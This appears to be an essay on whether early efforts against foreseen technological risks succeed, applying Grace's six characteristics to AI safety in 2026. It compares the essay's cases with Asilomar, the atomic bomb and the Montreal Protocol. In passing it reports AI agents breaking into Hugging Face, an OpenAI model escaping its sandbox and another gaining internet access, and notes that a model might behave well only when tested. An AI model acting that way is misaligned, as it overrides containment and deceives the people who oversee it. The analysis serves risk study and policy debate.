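The evidence that early efforts to address foreseen technological risks rarely succeed is weak. AI Impacts asked whether people make few such efforts or whether the efforts tend to fail. Its two searches for cases suggest that they are at least hard to find.

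It would make sense if people rarely tried to address technological risks early, because few funders will pay for work on an unfamiliar danger that leading scientists dismiss and that nobody expects for decades. Szilárd, for example, could not raise £2,000. But there would also be few known cases if many attempts had failed and been forgotten, so nobody knows whether the success rate is low.

The characteristics may still matter. In the discussion under Muehlhauser and Sinick's list of cases, one participant called the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, extremely successful. The treaty was a highly targeted effort, but another participant pointed out that experiments had confirmed the link between the gases and the damage. Scientists could also measure the gases in the air, so governments could tell whether the treaty was working. The treaty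 is therefore an encouraging example of targeted action, but it gives little reason to expect success where evidence or feedback is missing.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary effort has even odds of success and that each of the six characteristics halves those odds. An effort with all six would have odds of 1 to 64, or a 1.5 per cent chance, while one with only three would have odds of 1 to 8, or an 11 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these effects, but if they are close to this large, it matters a lot which characteristics AI safety work still has.

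The work may be worth doing even if its chance of success is low. One participant in the same discussion put the cost of tracking asteroids at about $100 million and the extinction risk it had removed at, generously, one in a million. At that price, removing a 9 per cent risk would be worth $9 trillion, and removing a risk of one in 10,000 would still be worth $10 billion. This calculation holds only if the work is more likely to help than to backfire.

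### AI and the six characteristics in late 2026

When Grace used the list in 2015, it described AI safety work fairly well. It no longer does.

| Characteristic | AI safety work around 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | High | High for the worst outcomes, lower for present incidents |
| Low scientific concern | Mostly | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Less so |
| Specific solution | Mixed | Mixed, with more everyday uses |
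| Low feedback | Yes | Much less so |
| Early action | Yes | Often not |

Concern among experts has changed the most. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The same year, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagreed with them, but eminent scientists also dissented at Asilomar.

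Researchers also get much more feedback, because they can test real models and study what goes wrong. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in outside researchers to analyse the breach. Such lessons are useful only to the extent that today's models resemble later ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) concedes that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A more capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

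Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. In 2013 Muehlhauser asked what anyone could do about AI that might arrive in the second half of the century. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. Because many forecasters now expect AI to match human experts in less than fifteen years, and the Hugging Face breach has already happened, most work that starts today is not early action.

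But work that began in 2013 was early action, so the first decade of AI safety research is becoming a test of P. The result may be hard to interpret. Paul Christiano, who took part in the conversation behind the six characteristics, later helped develop a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies used the method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which also made the chatbots much easier to sell. People disagree about whether this reduced the danger or made it come sooner.

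*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) lists thirteen ways in which AI far more capable than people could go wrong, and pairs each with past cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. These cases are a fair answer to anyone who thinks the fears have no basis in experience. They are weaker evidence about how likely the harm is, because Miller looked for precedents that had ended badly. Also, nearly any new danger looks familiar once someone breaks it into small enough parts. Grace's examples from 2015, such as government by non-humans, still have no precedent.

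Some forecasts have become simpler. Predicting that AI agents will break into computers they were supposed to leave alone no longer takes a long chain of reasoning, though predicting a permanent loss of human control is still complicated. The remedies also have other uses now. A technique for containing dangerous AI once seemed worthless unless the danger was real, but any company that gives AI agents access to its files can now use one.

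The claim that AI safety work has all six characteristics was therefore roughly true in 2015 and is mostly false now. This weakens the pessimistic argument, but the shorter lead that gives people a better idea of what to work on also leaves them less time to do it.

### Whether Berger's early bets were prescient

The six characteristics began as Alexander Berger's reasons for finding AI safety work unpromising. Berger now runs Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of that work. He told the news site Semafor that events now match what "my colleagues were predicting many years ago" and that the foundation's early bets on AI "look quite prescient" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood Research, which the foundation helped to start, was one of the two main organizations that OpenAI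 called in after the Hugging Face breach.

Berger's opinion deserves some weight because he started out sceptical. But he is praising the judgement of his own organisation, and he picked these predictions after seeing what happened. His colleagues must have made many others, and we can't tell from the interview how many of them failed. The bets need the same scrutiny. In 2017 the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company at the centre of the July breach. Whether that grant was prescient depends on whether it made OpenAI more careful or only helped it grow.

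A fairer test would score everything the foundation wrote about AI up to, say, 2017. Some of it was fairly specific. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. That looks sensible today, but hardly any outcome could prove a single forecast of 10 per cent wrong, so a scorer would need many forecasts. Open Philanthropy's own study of long-range forecasts found that old predictions are often too vague to judge.

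A correct prediction also does not show that the grants reduced any harm. Berger's claim that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy is better supported, since few others were paying for such work. That means the grants met their immediate aim. But Redwood was founded only in 2021 and analysed the breach after it had happened, so its work was not early action as MIRI defined it.

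### Whether P favours broad work

Muehlhauser's argument from P to broad work, such as improving institutions, holds only if broad work succeeds more often than targeted work. MIRI's cases cannot show that, because Sinick could not confirm the most promising example of broad work, the story of the Ford Foundation's think tank.

The Asilomar case suggests that the two kinds of work depend on each other. Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for the dangers of recombinant DNA many years in advance. Berg's committee relied on institutions that existed for other reasons, such as the National Academy of Sciences and the NIH. An earlier conference at Asilomar, on tumour viruses, had already made biologists more alert to hazards.

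Wider discussion of ethics may have helped too. In 1970 Maxine Singer invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, a bioethicist, who afterwards sent recommendations that included writing to a journal about ethical problems. Singer wrote such a letter three years later, although Grace could not tell whether Kass's advice had influenced her. All of this supports broad preparation. But the conference's most useful broad result, better training in handling germs, came from a fear about particular experiments. Someone trying to improve laboratory habits in general in 1973 might have found few biochemists willing to listen.

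P also concerns distant events, so it has little bearing on work that begins now. Institutions usually improve slowly, so if dangerous AI is five years away, a wiser civil service in 2045 will come too late to help.

### OpenAI's pauses and the moratorium of 1974

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The August pause covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and lasted about two weeks. OpenAI paused again from 20 September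 to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards, starting with the containment of models during research.

Like the biologists, OpenAI paused work it wanted to do and used the time to write rules. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It expects to revise its guidelines as it learns more, as the organisers of Asilomar did with theirs.

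The differences are larger. The biologists stopped a class of experiments across their whole field for about seven months, before any accident, while OpenAI stopped part of its own work for a couple of weeks at a time, after its containment had failed. OpenAI needed a second pause a month after announcing the first, which suggests that the August repairs were not enough, but also shows that the company was willing to stop again. The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that ignored its guidelines, whereas nobody outside OpenAI has comparable power over the company.

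Whether one company's pause is useful depends on its purpose. OpenAI can repair its own sandbox without anyone's agreement, but it can't slow the field by itself. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so slowing its training may have been less of a sacrifice than usual. Berg's colleagues were rivals too, but most of them depended on the same funder and none risked losing customers.

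### Grace's later case for slowing AI

Grace returned to the subject of restraint in late 2022 with an essay arguing that people who worry about AI should seriously consider slowing it down. *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview by Hear This Idea, notes that the essay came before the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Grace pointed out that people have held back many technologies, citing the moratorium on recombinant DNA as one example.

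*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, lists some of the methods Grace had in mind: declining to advance AI oneself, persuading others, changing incentives, writing policies and establishing social norms. Grace argued that worldwide coordination is not always difficult, observing that hardly anyone eats sand or wears Victorian dress. The point is serious, but nobody gains an advantage by eating sand, and restraint is hard when the first person to abandon it stands to gain something, as Joliot did.

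To answer the argument that a careful developer must race a careless one, Grace used a model from game theory in which the best choice depends heavily on the assumptions. As a simplified example, suppose a rival's AI project has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it finishes first. Your company has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first if it hurries and a 30 per cent chance if it takes care. With care, your own project has a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

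If hurrying raises your own risk to 40 per cent, the overall chance of disaster when you race is 40 per cent. When you take care, it is

(0.7 × 40) + (0.3 × 10) = 31 per cent

so you should slow down. But if hurrying raises your own risk only to 20 per cent, racing brings the overall chance to 30 per cent and becomes slightly the better choice. One number that nobody knows has reversed the advice.

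Grace thought that not racing is better under many reasonable assumptions, and that people too readily assume China would never cooperate. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports her, since the Americans raced a German project that had stalled. Today's AI companies, though, can see from each other's products that their rivals have not stalled.

### The cryptography findings and fission secrecy

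In early December 2026 two AI companies faced a decision much like Szilárd's. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

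Ord cautioned against treating the bomb's history as a guide, and his caution applies to any lessons drawn from 1939. His reasons were that the world was not on the brink of total war in 2022, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies were more likely than governments to develop them. The point about companies has held up well, but the one about weapons now looks less secure, since a way to break widely used cryptography can serve as a weapon.

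Some of the differences favour the two companies. Physicists in 1939 had no defence against an atomic bomb to offer anyone. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, so secrecy has to last only until people have switched to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the switch for their own systems to the first half of 2027, though many other organisations may take longer. The agreement is also easier to keep than Szilárd's, because it involves two companies and one government.

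But the two companies made their discoveries independently, which suggests that others could do the same. Ord notes that once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the problem, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, highlights their remark that American laboratories are not the only ones. They add that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Joliot's group also doubted that silence would keep rivals ignorant, and took that as a reason to publish. The companies instead decided to speed up work on the defence, which is a better response when there is a defence to work on.

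They have also given information away just by speaking. Ord argues that one of the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project was that a bomb could be built. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might prove impossible, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. Small clues can also reveal secrets. Soviet readers of the official American report on the bomb, published in 1945, compared two versions sentence by sentence. They noticed that the second left out a line about reactor poisoning, a build-up of material that absorbs neutrons, and so learned that it mattered.

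Anyone looking for weaknesses in cryptography now knows that some exist. The two companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which may make it harder for rivals to tell which models were capable enough. But the companies could hardly have stayed silent, because people will not replace working encryption without a reason. Saying only a little also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets before the companies and the government coordinated what they said.

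Even if the secret holds until everyone has switched, anyone who has stored older messages encrypted with the weak methods could still read them later.
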